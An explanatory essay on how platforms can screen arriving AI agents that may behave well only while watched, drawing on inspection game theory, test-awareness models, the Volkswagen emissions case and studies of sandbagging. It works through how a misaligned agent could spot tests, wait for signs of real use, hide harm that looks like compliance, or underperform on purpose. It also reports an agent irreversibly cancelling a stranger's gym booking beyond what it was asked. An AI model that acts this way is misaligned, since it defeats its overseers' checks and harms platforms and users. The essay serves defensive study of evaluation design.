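# Screening AI agents on arrival when they may behave well only while watched

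## What a platform can learn by checking an arriving agent

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that takes a goal in plain language and pursues it by repeatedly planning a step, acting through software tools and observing the result. People and companies now send agents to shop, book, bargain and complain on platforms that neither built nor run them. A platform is any service, marketplace or network that decides whether to let an agent in. Admission screening means trying to find out whether an arriving agent is safe before it crosses a trust boundary, the point at which it gains new access or powers. This is hard because an agent may practice strategic evasion, which means behaving well while observed in order to break the rules later.

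Agents already buy things in large numbers. Meta reported in October 2026 that 10 million people in the United States had downloaded its Muse agent within 40 days, that shopping was its most common use and that purchases averaged more than $200 (Birch, 2026, *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*). Platforms have no standard way of handling these agents. *Businesses Treat Your AI Agent 3 Different Ways* (Manic, 2026) describes three businesses that dealt with their customers' agents in three different ways in October alone. Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026* require any agent that uses its seller services to identify itself as automated, comply with an Agent Policy and stop when Amazon asks. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) goes further, proposing that third-party auditors benchmark every agent before it may bid in a marketplace. Agents would carry cryptographic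 certificates as a kind of professional licence, and outside agents would run inside a wrapper that confines them and reports on their behaviour.

### A marketplace and its arrivals

A marketplace for household goods that lets agents place orders and issue refunds can see every order, refund and message that passes through its systems. It cannot see an agent's aims or its weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how the model behaves). A small seller's agent might arrive to handle complaints and, in its first week, refund forty customers who each sent a photograph of broken crockery. The platform's records of that week would be the same whether the agent was honest or was going to start sending refunds to an accomplice's account in the third week.

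Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, describe this opacity wherever agents cross between organisations. Neither side can inspect the design, configuration or running state of the other's agent, and each keeps its logs to itself. On the open internet, they argue, an organisation cannot assume that a stranger's agent has compatible incentives or that nobody has tampered with it, and may not know whom the agent works for. They also doubt that watching the agent's behaviour helps much, because the evidence builds up only over many interactions and a hostile agent can easily manipulate it. A marketplace is somewhat better placed because it can make entry conditional on terms and run the shared logs itself, but its terms still do not let it inspect the agent's internals.

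An agent can be unsafe because of its own aims or because of what someone has done to it. A misaligned agent has aims that conflict with the platform's rules. Training can produce such aims unintentionally. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a system trained to get high task scores may come to put the score above the spirit of its instructions. In the marketplace, an agent that learned to close complaints quickly might do so by refunding everyone.

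A compromised agent is one that was sound until an outsider took it over or altered it. Reid and colleagues describe how this could happen through a shared online tool, such as a market data feed. An attacker slips instructions into the tool's replies, agents read them along with the data they requested, and within hours the same instructions are running in agents at dozens of unconnected organisations. A misaligned agent already has its fault when it arrives, so there is something for a check on arrival to find, but a compromised agent may have been sound when it passed. An attacker can also plant a backdoor during training, in which case the fault is present on arrival but dormant.

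An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and may answer for it. The operator's intentions are poor evidence about the agent. Holistic AI (2026), a vendor of AI governance software, reported that an Australian man asked his agent to book a gym class and, when he was fourth on the waiting list, asked whether it could move him up. The agent discovered that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. Without being told to remove anyone, it cancelled the reservation of the member at the top of the list and moved its user up. The cancellation could not be undone. It is just as possible for an obedient agent to carry out its operator's fraud exactly as instructed.

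Misaligned agents, compromised agents and operators differ in whether they can plan around a check and whether they can be penalized. A misaligned agent that is capable enough can work out that it is being tested and adjust. A compromised agent does not need to, because the outsider who altered it can plan in advance. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of the Volkswagen diesels whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode without reasoning about regulators. The operator can also plan, but it has money, a name and an account to lose. According to Reid and colleagues, an AI cannot be sanctioned or answer for its actions, and the threats of dismissal and liability that restrain people do not work on agents whose identities come and go.

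A platform can shut an agent out, but the prospect of exclusion may not change how the agent behaves beforehand. If an outsider has hijacked the agent, the platform will usually have no way to penalize that outsider. The party that plans the evasion may therefore differ from the party that is penalized for it, whereas in the standard theory of inspection they are the same.

### What a pass is worth

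A check is informative if safe and unsafe agents pass it at different rates. Only then should the result change what the platform believes, and Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change:

P(unsafe | pass) = P(unsafe) × P(pass | unsafe) ÷ [P(unsafe) × P(pass | unsafe) + P(safe) × P(pass | safe)]

The left-hand side is the probability that an agent is unsafe given that it has passed. Suppose that 1% of arriving agents are unsafe, that safe agents pass 95% of the time, and that unsafe agents pass 40% of the time. Of 10,000 arrivals, 9,900 are safe and 9,405 of these pass; 100 are unsafe and 40 of these pass. The platform therefore admits 9,445 agents, of which 40 are unsafe, so the risk falls from 1% among arrivals to about 0.42% among admitted agents. It refuses the other 555, of which 60 (about 11%) are unsafe, so most of the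 agents it refuses are safe even though the check works.

If the unsafe agents recognise the check and behave like safe agents while it runs, they also pass 95% of the time. The platform then admits 9,500 agents, 95 of them unsafe, so the risk that an admitted agent is unsafe is 1%, the same as before the check.

| Unsafe agents' response to the check | Unsafe agents that pass | Unsafe share of agents admitted | Agents refused per 10,000 | Unsafe share of agents refused |
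|---|---|---|---|---|
| None recognises it | 40% | 0.42% | 555 | 10.8% |
| Half recognise it | 67.5% | 0.71% | 528 | 6.2% |
| All recognise it | 95% | 1.00% | 500 | 1.0% |
| All recognise it and take more care than safe agents | 99% | 1.04% | 496 | 0.2% |

In the bottom row, a pass makes it slightly more likely that an agent is unsafe, since an agent that knows it is being tested may try harder to pass than an honest one. But the refusals column should worry the platform more, because it is the one the platform can observe. Refusals fall from 555 in 10,000 with a check that more than halves the risk to 500 with a check that does nothing, and a rise of about half a percentage point in the safe agents' pass rate would produce the same fall. To know which row it is in, the platform needs the pass rate of unsafe agents, which it cannot measure on arrivals without knowing which of them are unsafe.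 It can build unsafe agents of its own and put them through the check, but that only shows how often the check catches the evaders the platform was able to build.

More tests can provide strong evidence that a system is safe if a misaligned system would misbehave as often in tests as in real use. Kovařík and colleagues start from even odds that a system is misaligned, and suppose that a misaligned one has a fixed 1% chance of misbehaving on any given task. A clean record over 1,000 tests then lowers the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. They call this the naive case for safety because it depends entirely on the fixed 1%. A system that can tell tests from real use, and misbehaves only in real use, would pass all 1,000 tests, so its clean record would leave the odds even.

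A platform learns almost nothing about an agent's safety from some gates already in use, because they were built to separate software from people. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (September 2026), Schneier published a message from a sender that described itself as an autonomous agent with 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. The sender said that captchas, the reputation of its internet address and minimum account ages stopped it repeatedly, and that sites refused bots whether or not they declared themselves. Schneier did not verify this account.

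An inspector can miss a violation or raise a false alarm, which is a finding against an agent that did nothing wrong. The detection probability is the chance that an inspector finds a violation if someone commits one. The marketplace's check in the top row raises 495 false alarms to stop 60 unsafe agents, and each of the 495 has an operator who may take the business elsewhere. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter on the theory of verification, points out that both sides benefit from avoiding false alarms. Strategic evasion does not change the detection probability. The platform might recognise every crooked refund it examined and still learn nothing from a week's trial, because a strategic agent may commit no violations during that week.

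### Inspection as a game

*Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) defines an inspection game as a mathematical model in which an inspector verifies that another party follows certain rules. The inspector has the resources for only partial verification, the other party may have an interest in breaking the rules, and the analyst must assume that it will break them strategically. The theory grew out of arms control studies in the 1960s. Its most developed application is the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) presents the subject as an extension of ordinary statistical testing, in which the test becomes a game because the inspected party can manipulate the data.

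Quality control also means sampling on a limited budget, but Avenhaus and Krieger set it apart because it has no adversary. A factory that tests one light bulb in fifty can treat the share of defective bulbs as a fact about its machinery, which stays the same whatever the sampling plan. Bulbs do not put off failing until the inspector has gone home. The 40% pass rate in the marketplace has no such stability: it can climb to 95% as soon as word of the check gets round, without any change in what the agents are after. (Engineers do sometimes borrow the mathematics of inspection games for machines, by supposing, pessimistically, that a fault will strike at the worst possible moment.)

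The players in the marketplace are the platform, which acts as inspector, and the arriving agent, which can be treated for now as one player with its operator. For each refund, the platform chooses whether to inspect, and the agent chooses whether to issue it honestly or steal. Each player's payoff depends on both choices. An inspection costs the platform a little whatever it finds. An undetected theft costs the platform much more and profits the agent and its operator, while a detected theft leaves them worse off than if the agent had been honest.

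No fixed pair of choices by the platform and the agent is stable. If the platform inspects every refund, stealing is unprofitable, so the agent is honest and the platform would do better to save the money it spends on inspections. Once it stops inspecting, stealing becomes profitable again. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) finds the same cycle between ticket inspectors and passengers on Munich's public transport.

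A mixed strategy, in which a player chooses between its options at random with set probabilities, breaks the circle. The platform might, for example, inspect each refund with a probability of one in twenty, so that no agent can predict which refunds will be inspected. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, mixed or not, in which neither player can gain by changing only its own. In games like this one, some cheating typically remains at equilibrium, because an inspector who never expected to catch anyone would have no reason to keep paying for inspections.

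Commitment is valuable because of that last difficulty. It is the inspector's ability to announce a policy and be believed to follow it, and Avenhaus and colleagues call an inspector who does this a leader. Without commitment, an agent can foresee that the platform will grow lax once everyone behaves. If the platform commits to a frequency of checks, the agent's side takes that frequency as given and works out whether cheating is worthwhile, so a high enough frequency can deter cheating that the platform would otherwise have had to catch. The founding documents of nuclear safeguards include the same aim, deterrence "by the risk of early detection".

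The theory fits a passenger or a government that dislikes penalties fairly well. It fits an arriving agent to the extent that the agent's behaviour responds to the chance of getting caught. Kovařík and colleagues stress that the agent need not have desires or understanding in any deep sense, as long as it behaves as if it were reasoning strategically. Inspection can still catch violations by an agent that ignores penalties entirely, or by a hijacked agent whose controller loses nothing when the platform expels it, but the threat of detection will not deter them.

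### What the platform can set

The marketplace can choose its sampling (which orders and refunds it inspects, and how many). It can impose a quarantine, a period of restricted access and closer observation before full admission, perhaps a month in which the agent may refund no more than $50 at a time. It can also penalize misconduct it finds, for example by suspending the agent or keeping a deposit that the operator paid on entry. These measures depend on one another. Occasional inspection deters theft only if the marketplace penalizes the thefts it finds, and an evasive agent that knows how long the quarantine lasts can behave well until it ends.

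People disagree about what these checks can achieve. Sceptics hold that good behaviour under observation proves little, because an agent that recognises a check will pass it. Advocates of realistic testing answer that when tests look just like real work, an unsafe agent must either risk exposure in the tests or hold back after admission as well. Others, drawing on arms control and ticket inspection, would keep inspecting at random after admission and make sure that violators lose more than they gain. Some would instead vary the inspections according to the harm an action could do and the agent's record so far. Avenhaus similarly reports that inspectors should work hardest where violators stand to gain most. Still others would not judge the agent's character at all. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) proposes that a service verify who sent the agent and what that person permitted, then put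 its own limits on consequential actions, since a hijacked agent will not keep to its permission.

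## The case that good behaviour under observation proves little

Sceptics accept that tests catch some unsafe agents. But they doubt that a clean record is good evidence about the agents that pass, because its value depends on an assumption about how those agents choose their behaviour. Kovařík and colleagues illustrate the argument with an imaginary coding assistant that a company hopes to offer to the public and use on confidential government work. The company gives the assistant 1,000 test tasks and, if it finds no violation, releases it for 10,000 real ones. On each task the assistant either complies, by writing secure code, or violates, by writing code with a security hole. The company initially puts the chance that the assistant is misaligned at 50%. A misaligned assistant would prefer to write insecure code once released.

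### One clean record under two assumptions

In the naive argument for safety, a misaligned assistant has a fixed 1% chance of writing a hole in each task. It would pass all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, so a clean record lowers the odds of misalignment from even to about 1 in 23,000. A misaligned assistant would write about 100 holes in the release's 10,000 tasks, so at those odds the company can expect about 0.004 holes.

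This figure is fragile even if the assistant isn't acting strategically. An assistant that writes a hole once in 10,000 tasks would pass all 1,000 tests 90% of the time, so its clean record would barely change the odds. But the company could fix that by paying for more tests, since 100,000 tests would expose the rarer habit as reliably as 1,000 expose the more common one.

If the assistant instead knows which tasks are tests, a misaligned one can comply in every test and commit a violation in every real task. The chance that the assistant is misaligned then stays at 50% even if it passes 100,000 tests, and the company should expect 5,000 holes (a 50% chance of 10,000).

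The argument depends on the assistant caring only about what happens after release. If training had made writing holes rewarding in itself, the assistant might write them and be caught even in tests it recognised.

A platform is usually closer to the second case than the company is. The company owns the assistant and can run a fresh copy on each task, so no copy knows how many tasks came before. An arriving agent normally keeps its own memory, or its operator keeps records, and either can count the days of a trial. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, prove that if an agent remembers everything and the evaluator cannot commit to a testing policy in advance, no scheme of tests leaves the evaluator better off than deciding on its initial beliefs alone. This holds even if the evaluator picks the number of tests at random.

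The proof works backwards. Suppose there can be at most 1,000 tests. A misaligned agent that has counted 1,000 knows that the next task is real, and misbehaves. For an evaluator that foresees this, the agent's good behaviour so far gives no new reason for confidence, so it will release the agent at that point only if it was confident enough to do so without any tests. The 1,000th test is therefore not a useful stopping point, and the same reasoning then rules out the 999th.

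### Waiting for an unmistakable sign

The sceptical argument does not require complete knowledge of this kind, which is an extreme assumption. Kovařík and colleagues borrow a "truth-or-nothing" model from Chen and colleagues, in which the agent usually cannot tell whether it is in a test or in real use. On each task it sees either nothing informative or a decisive clue, something that could occur only in a test or only in real use. For a shopping agent, a decisive clue might be a payment that appears in an outside bank account. The agent has imperfect recall, so it must judge each task on its own, but it knows how many tests there are and how often clues occur.

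A misaligned agent obviously complies when it sees proof of a test and breaks the rules when it sees proof of real use. When it sees neither, its best choice depends on which kind of proof it expects to see.

Suppose that tests never give themselves away and that a share q of real tasks do. An agent that violates only on proof of real use passes every test, and then violates on a share q of its real tasks. It could be bolder and also violate on a small fraction ε of the tasks without a clue. After release, that would add violations on a further (1 − q)ε of its real tasks. With 1,000 tests, however, it would also create a chance of about 1,000ε that the evaluator refuses it, and refusal would cost it the share q that it was sure of. For an agent that minds honest work after release no more than it minds refusal, waiting is better if

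1,000 × q > 1 − q, which means q > 1/1,001.

So the agent complies in every test as soon as it expects slightly more than one real task in 1,001 to be recognisable as real. If 1% are recognisable, it will write 100 holes in 10,000 real tasks, the same damage that the naive case expected from an assistant with a 1% habit. A company relying on the naive case would have put the chance of that damage at 1 in 23,000, when it is still 1 in 2.

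More tests can make screening worse in one respect, because a longer series gives the agent more to lose from a careless violation, so it becomes more patient. The table applies a formula from Chen and colleagues' appendix to several cases.

| Real tasks with a decisive clue | Tests with a decisive clue | Number of tests | Chance that a misaligned agent passes | Violations in 10,000 real tasks if it passes |
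|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | None | 1,000 | 100% | 100 |
| 1 in 5,000 | None | 1,000 | 45% | 10 |
| 1 in 5,000 | None | 5,000 | 100% | 2 |
| None | 999 in 1,000 | 100 | 90% | 10,000 |
| None | 999 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 37% | 9,990 |

When the agent can recognise one real task in 5,000 as real, increasing the number of tests from 1,000 to 5,000 raises a misaligned agent's chance of passing from 45% to 100%. The extra tests reduce the damage the agent does after release, but testing no longer catches it, so the longer clean record is not better evidence of its aims.

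The result reverses when the clues are in the tests. If 999 tests in 1,000 contain proof that they are tests, and real tasks never contain proof either way, an agent that sees no clue can infer that it is probably on a real task. It is unlikely to get a better opportunity, so it violates. The rare test without a clue therefore catches it, and more tests make this more likely. The chance of catching the agent is about 10% with 100 tests and about 63% with 1,000. An agent that isn't caught, however, violates on nearly every real task.

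The sceptical case therefore depends mostly on whether real use contains some sign that a test can never contain. Chen and colleagues prove that if every sign the agent might see has at least some minimum chance of appearing in a test, enough tests will almost surely expose a misaligned agent, even one that usually guesses correctly whether it is being tested. Their proof assumes an agent that would rather not be released than behave well after release, and such an agent is impatient, which weakens the sceptical case. If it loses as much from each honest task as it gains from a violation, it will wait for a sure sign of real use only if about half of all real tasks contain one. A thief's refund agent is unlikely to be so impatient, since the thief loses almost nothing when it handles a refund honestly.

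A capable agent may also not need decisive proof. *If this were a test how much would it cost*, a later post on the same problem, has the agent estimate what its current situation would cost to fake and whether an evaluator would spend that much. A marketplace can cheaply stage a $30 refund for a broken bowl, but would find it much harder to stage a year of trade with real suppliers.

### Harm that looks like compliance

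Suppose a company solved all of this and made its tests identical to real work, which is the aim of the next view of screening. For that case, Kovařík and colleagues add a third option, "pretend", alongside complying and openly violating. An agent that pretends takes the action that best serves a misaligned agent without any risk of detection. This gains it more than complying would, but less than an open violation. Pretending and complying look the same to the evaluator, so a misaligned agent never has a reason to comply.

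Pretending might mean leaving a weakness in code that reviewers miss, or approving an accomplice's marketplace claim that comes with a convincing photograph of a broken plate. With 1,000 tests, the agent does best to pretend every time if each hidden harm is worth more than 1/1,001 as much to it as an open violation. The calculation is the same as for waiting, except that the gain is small and steady instead of large and occasional. If each hidden theft is worth a hundredth of an open one, 10,000 fraudulent refunds are worth as much to the agent as 100 open thefts, and its record stays clean.

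In this case, the agent misbehaves both during and after the tests. The evaluator has the evidence but cannot recognise it. Examining each result more closely might help, but making the tests more realistic would not.

Honest mistakes make the problem harder. A well-meaning assistant that accidentally leaves a hole in one of every 1,000 tasks, on average, has a 63% chance of failing a zero-tolerance policy over 1,000 tasks. A company that wants to keep such assistants has to forgive a few holes, and a misaligned assistant can then deliberately leave that many without failing.

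### The Volkswagen software

A machine can behave differently under test without any scheming of its own, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. In the statement of facts attached to the US Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, Volkswagen admitted that its managers had concluded in about 2006 that they could not build a diesel engine that both met new American limits on nitrogen oxides and attracted enough buyers. Regulators tested cars on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car run at speed without moving, and followed published driving patterns. Engineers wrote software that recognised those patterns and kept the car within the limit during a test. On the road, the car cut back its emissions controls and sometimes emitted 35 times as much as the standard allowed.

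A later revision of the software closely fits the truth-or-nothing model. In 2012 some cars developed hardware faults, and engineers suspected that these cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They decided that cars should start in road mode and switch to test mode only when the software recognised a test. To make recognition more reliable, they added a check on the steering wheel, which nobody turns on a dynamometer. In the model's terms, the new default was to violate unless a sign of testing appeared, which was safe for Volkswagen only as long as every test supplied that sign.

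Researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions from three cars on ordinary roads. Two of them, both Volkswagens with software that lowered emissions during tests, emitted up to about 40 times the limit that applied in tests. Regulators could see the discrepancy but didn't know its cause. Volkswagen's staff gave them false explanations for more than a year, until an employee disobeyed instructions in August 2015 and told them that the cars treated emissions differently on the dynamometer. By then the company had sold hundreds of thousands of cars with such software in the United States. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the agency announced within days of its first public notice against the company that it would start screening for such devices.

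Contag, Li and colleagues argue in *How They Did It* that the official emissions tests created the opportunity to cheat because they were standardised and treated the car as a black box, measuring only what came out of the tailpipe. A platform can vary its tests, but it can't easily avoid treating an arriving agent as a black box. Contag and colleagues could analyse the engine's code, whereas a platform has no access to the agent's weights.

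Volkswagen's engineers intended to cheat, so the case is a better guide to compromised agents and dishonest operators than to agents that go wrong by themselves. Kovařík and colleagues also give an example of evasion that nobody intended. Researchers evolving digital organisms tried to keep out fast replicators by measuring replication in particular episodes, and the organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and fast in all the others. Weeds have come to resemble crops in much the same way, because farmers pull up the ones they can tell apart from the crop. A marketplace that lets operators adjust a refused agent and resubmit it until it passes could similarly select for agents that evade the screening, even if every operator is honest.

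Openly tuning a product to a test can have a similar effect. After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. The University of Michigan reports that about 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and that average emissions were more than six times the standard. Those manufacturers had not hidden their devices, which they claimed were covered by legal exemptions.

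### What a pass still shows

The sceptical argument is about what an agent chooses to do, but a test also shows some of what it can do. Kovařík and colleagues concede that even an agent that recognises every test cannot fake an ability it lacks. If the coding assistant writes secure code in 1,000 varied tasks, the company knows it can, which rules out simple incompetence as a source of security holes. For many arriving agents, incompetence may be a likelier problem than deliberate misbehaviour.

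Tests set only a lower bound on ability, because an agent can underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In one evaluation that Kovařík and colleagues reproduce, Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 read that a high score in biology would prevent its deployment and planned to answer some questions incorrectly. It then reasoned that the exercise looked like a test of ethical behaviour and submitted the correct answers. A trial can therefore show a platform that an agent can process refunds, but not that it cannot break into the payment system.

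*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) challenges Google DeepMind's argument, based on test results, that a model lacked the awareness and stealth needed to scheme. It objects that the tests observed behaviour on specific tasks, whereas the safety claim was that the model itself lacked dangerous abilities. It concludes that black-box behavioural tests alone cannot justify a high-stakes deployment.

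Tests also catch agents that are careless, faulty or not strategic, and for these the naive case is roughly right. A refund agent with a bug that sends 1% of payments to the wrong account will almost certainly fail within 1,000 trial refunds. A trial on a booking system with the same flaw might well have exposed the agent that cancelled a stranger's gym booking, because that agent was not waiting until it was unobserved.

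Capable models also misbehave fairly often under test. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) reports that models in simulated scenarios showed risky strategic behaviour at an average rate of 57% when the scenarios were built around games, and 29% when they were about the model's awareness of its own situation. The researchers think it more likely that models recognised the latter scenarios as evaluations and adjusted than that they were safer there. They may be right, but a low rate alone cannot settle the question, since well-behaved models would also produce one.

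Kovařík and colleagues call the evidence that testing will eventually stop working "far from conclusive", and they want evaluators to design tests on the assumption that the agent may be strategic. A follow-up post, *Evaluation as a cooperation enabling tool*, adds that evaluation is much less useful alone than combined with tools such as commitments, reputation and penalties.

The value of a test to a platform therefore depends on the mix of agents that arrive. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 arrivals are unsafe, and that 80 of these are simply faulty while the other 20 recognise the test and behave well during it. A thorough test that removed all 80 and passed every safe agent would cut the unsafe share from 1% to about 0.2%. That is a useful reduction, but repeating the test would remove none of the remaining 20.

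## The case for tests that look like real work

Advocates of realistic testing think platforms should focus on tests that agents cannot recognise. An agent that cannot tell a staged refund request from a real one has to treat the two alike, so any restraint it shows to pass the tests also protects customers.

### One rate of misbehaviour

Kovařík and colleagues work this out for the same coding assistant, which faces 1,000 tests and, if it passes them all, 10,000 real tasks. This time the tests look exactly like real work, and the assistant remembers nothing from one task to the next. It therefore cannot behave differently in tests than in real tasks, and can choose only the probability p of writing a security hole in any given task.

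Let each violation after release be worth 1 to a misaligned assistant, each honest real task v (some number below 1), and refusal 0. What it does in tests has no value to it except through the decision to release it. With N tests, it passes with probability (1 − p)^N, and its expected payoff is

(1 − p)^N × [p + (1 − p)v] × 10,000.

Raising p increases the value of each real task but lowers the chance of ever getting one. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best compromise:

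p = 1 − N ÷ [(N + 1)(1 − v)],

or p = 0 if the formula gives a negative number. The 10,000 has dropped out. A single violation in a test forfeits every real task, however many there are, which is why 1,000 tests can restrain an agent over ten times as many tasks.

An assistant that is indifferent between honest work and refusal has v = 0, so its best violation rate is 1/(N + 1), or one in 1,001 tasks. It passes all 1,000 tests with probability (1,000/1,001)^1,000, about 37%, and then writes about 10 holes in 10,000 real tasks. If the company began with even odds, a clean record lowers the chance of misalignment only to 27%, compared with 1 in 23,000 in the naive case. But the company should expect fewer than 3 holes after release, compared with 5,000 if the assistant recognised every test. With 10,000 tests, the assistant would commit violations about a tenth as often. It would still pass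 about 37% of the time, and would then write about one hole in the 10,000 real tasks.

Small changes in v make a large difference. The table applies the formula to agents that differ only in how much they like or dislike honest work.

| Value of an honest task (a violation is worth 1) | Chance of a violation in each task | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Violations in 10,000 real tasks if it passes |
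|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 1.1% | 1 in 57,000 | 109 |
| −0.001 | 0.2% | 14% | 20 |
| 0 | 0.1% | 37% | 10 |
| 0.0005 | 0.05% | 61% | 5 |
| 0.001 or more | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The tests catch agents that dislike honest work and deter misbehavior by agents that like it. The formula reaches zero when v = 1/(N + 1), so an agent that values an honest task at more than 1/(N + 1) of a violation never misbehaves. In the marketplace, a refund agent might earn its operator 30 cents for each complaint it handles honestly and $30 for each refund it diverts to an accomplice. Each honest task is then worth a hundredth of a theft, and 100 tests would keep the agent honest as long as it could not tell which refunds were real.

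This result, remarkable for so few tests, depends on refusal being final. Chen and colleagues, who study a closely related model, note that a misaligned agent may hold back less if another agent with similar aims could get in after it fails. On a platform, the same operator can often return under a new name. If returning were free and unlimited, the operator could keep resubmitting an agent that stole in almost every task until one copy happened to pass. The result also covers only violations that the platform would recognise.

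### Catching bad agents or keeping them honest

A platform does not have to want every misaligned agent gone. It might do better to keep one that behaves well nearly all the time. Chen and colleagues work out when, using a model in which an evaluator decides whether to let an agent perform one real task. A good action is worth G to the evaluator and a bad action costs it 1. An aligned agent shares those payoffs. A misaligned agent gains R from the bad action and loses 1 by taking the good one, and everyone gets 0 if the evaluator refuses. The evaluator cannot fine the agent or restrict what it does. It can only run tests and prevent the agent from remembering them. (*Friend or Foe* (2025) takes the complementary route, limiting what a possibly misaligned AI knows and decides instead of testing it.)

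Testing under these conditions has two effects. The screening effect is that some misaligned agents misbehave in a test and the evaluator refuses them. The disciplining effect is that the misaligned agents it lets in behave better than they would like, because they can't rule out that they are still being tested.

How much discipline can achieve depends on R. A misaligned agent would rather stay out than take the good action more than R/(R + 1) of the time. The evaluator gains from admitting a misaligned agent only if it takes the good action more than 1/(G + 1) of the time. Some rate of good behaviour suits them both only if R/(R + 1) is greater than 1/(G + 1), which simplifies to R > 1/G. If R is below 1/G, the best the evaluator can do is keep misaligned agents out.

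Suppose an honest refund is worth $1 to the marketplace and a crooked one costs it $30. Then G is 1/30, and the dividing line is R = 30. An agent with R = 10 will behave well at most 91% of the time. At that rate the marketplace loses about $1.80 per refund, so it should refuse the agent. An agent with R = 100 will behave well up to 99% of the time. At that rate the marketplace earns about 69 cents per refund, even though it knows the agent is misaligned. The marketplace can afford to keep the second agent because that agent has more to gain from theft, relative to its dislike of honest work.

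### What the evaluator has to promise

Chen and colleagues' Proposition 1 shows that an evaluator that can commit to a number of tests and an admission rule can, with enough tests, get arbitrarily close to the best possible outcome on either side of the line. If R is at most 1/G, it admits only agents that pass every test. More tests make a misaligned agent more careful, but they also give it more chances to slip, and the second effect is larger. With R = 10, the agent passes 10 tests about 15% of the time and 50 tests about 0.3% of the time.

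If R is above 1/G, the evaluator should forgive some violations. It sets a pass mark just under R/(R + 1), which for R = 100 means good behaviour in nearly 99% of tests. A misaligned agent then aims just above the mark and almost always gets in, as does every aligned one. Commitment matters because the marketplace would still profit from admitting some agents that fall slightly short. It breaks even at about 97%, so an agent that behaved well in 98% of its tests would be profitable. But if the marketplace admits that agent, agents no longer have a reason to meet the pass mark.

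Proposition 2 drops the assumption of commitment, and the evaluator keeps most of the benefit. It can still do as well as if it knew which agents were misaligned and refused them all. It approaches that outcome as the number of tests grows if R is at or below 1/G, and reaches it with a finite number of tests if R is higher (44 in the marketplace with R = 100). But it loses the extra profit from well-disciplined misaligned agents. If admitting them were profitable on average, the evaluator would always admit them, and they would then have no reason to behave. In equilibrium, they are honest just often enough for the evaluator to break even on them.

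These results assume that the agent has no idea whether it is in a test. Proposition 3 limits the sceptical case by showing that clues do not keep a misaligned agent from being caught if each clue has some minimum chance of appearing in a test, even if clues are related from one test to the next. The result requires an evaluator with commitment. There must be some clue after which a misaligned agent behaves well at most R/(R + 1) of the time, because otherwise admission would leave it worse off than refusal. In a long enough series of tests, that clue keeps appearing, and the agent eventually misbehaves on seeing it.

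"Long enough" may mean a very large number of tests. Suppose that R is 100 and that clues correctly identify 90% of real tasks. If clues also identify 90% of tests, the evaluator needs about 10 tests before a misaligned agent stops violating every time a clue points to real use. The evaluator needs about 100 tests if clues identify 99% of them, and about 1,000 if clues identify 99.9%. The proposition also guarantees only screening, not the extra gain from discipline.

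Chen and colleagues chose a misaligned agent that dislikes honest work as a worst case for discipline. They also consider an agent that would rather work honestly than stay out. With enough tests, the evaluator can get good behaviour from this agent every time, even without commitment, which agrees with the last row of the table.

An arriving agent will usually do several kinds of work. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to several test scenarios and many rounds of real use. An agent may then behave well in one scenario because it hopes to misbehave in another. In the marketplace, it might handle every refund honestly to keep its access to sellers' payout details, so a clean record on refunds would be poor evidence about payouts. Working out such an agent's best strategy is intractable in general, but the algorithms that Tewolde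 and colleagues tested converged on a strategy within minutes for a problem with 4 million decision points. An evaluator could therefore at least calculate how a clever agent might respond to a proposed set of tests.

### Paying to see what the other side will do

Tests cost money, and a platform that has come to trust its agents will be tempted to skip them. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies that temptation. In its example, Alice is considering letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If the assistant cooperates, she and Bobble share a profit of $50,000. If it defects, Bobble takes the whole $150,000. Alice expects it to defect, so she declines, and neither of them earns anything.

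Bobble then shares part of the assistant's source code. For $7,000, Alice can now have a programmer run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and learn what the assistant will do. The assistant either cannot tell that it is in the sandbox or cannot react to being there.

There is now an equilibrium in which they do business. Bobble has the assistant defect 7% of the time, while Alice pays for the simulation five times in six and otherwise trusts blindly. These frequencies leave each side indifferent between its two options. Trusting blindly exposes Alice to a 7% chance of losing $100,000, an expected loss of $7,000, which is what the simulation costs. Defecting brings Bobble $150,000, but only the one time in six that Alice doesn't simulate, so it averages $25,000, the same as Bobble's honest share. On average, Alice comes out $16,250 ahead and Bobble $25,000 ahead. If the simulation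 cost half as much, Bobble would defect half as often, but Alice would still simulate five times in six, because that frequency depends on Bobble's incentives, not on the simulation's price.

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this works in a wide class of games in which distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation. If simulation is cheap enough, these games have an equilibrium that leaves both sides better off, although the bad equilibrium, in which Alice expects theft and walks away, still exists. So the operator of an honest agent has a reason to want the platform to test it, and perhaps to help pay for the test. In other games, simulation leaves both sides worse off. If two partners keep their profits in an account behind a password that one of them chose, and the other can learn it by simulating the choice, the partnership will never start. An operator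 with trade secrets in its agent's instructions might avoid a testing platform for a similar reason.

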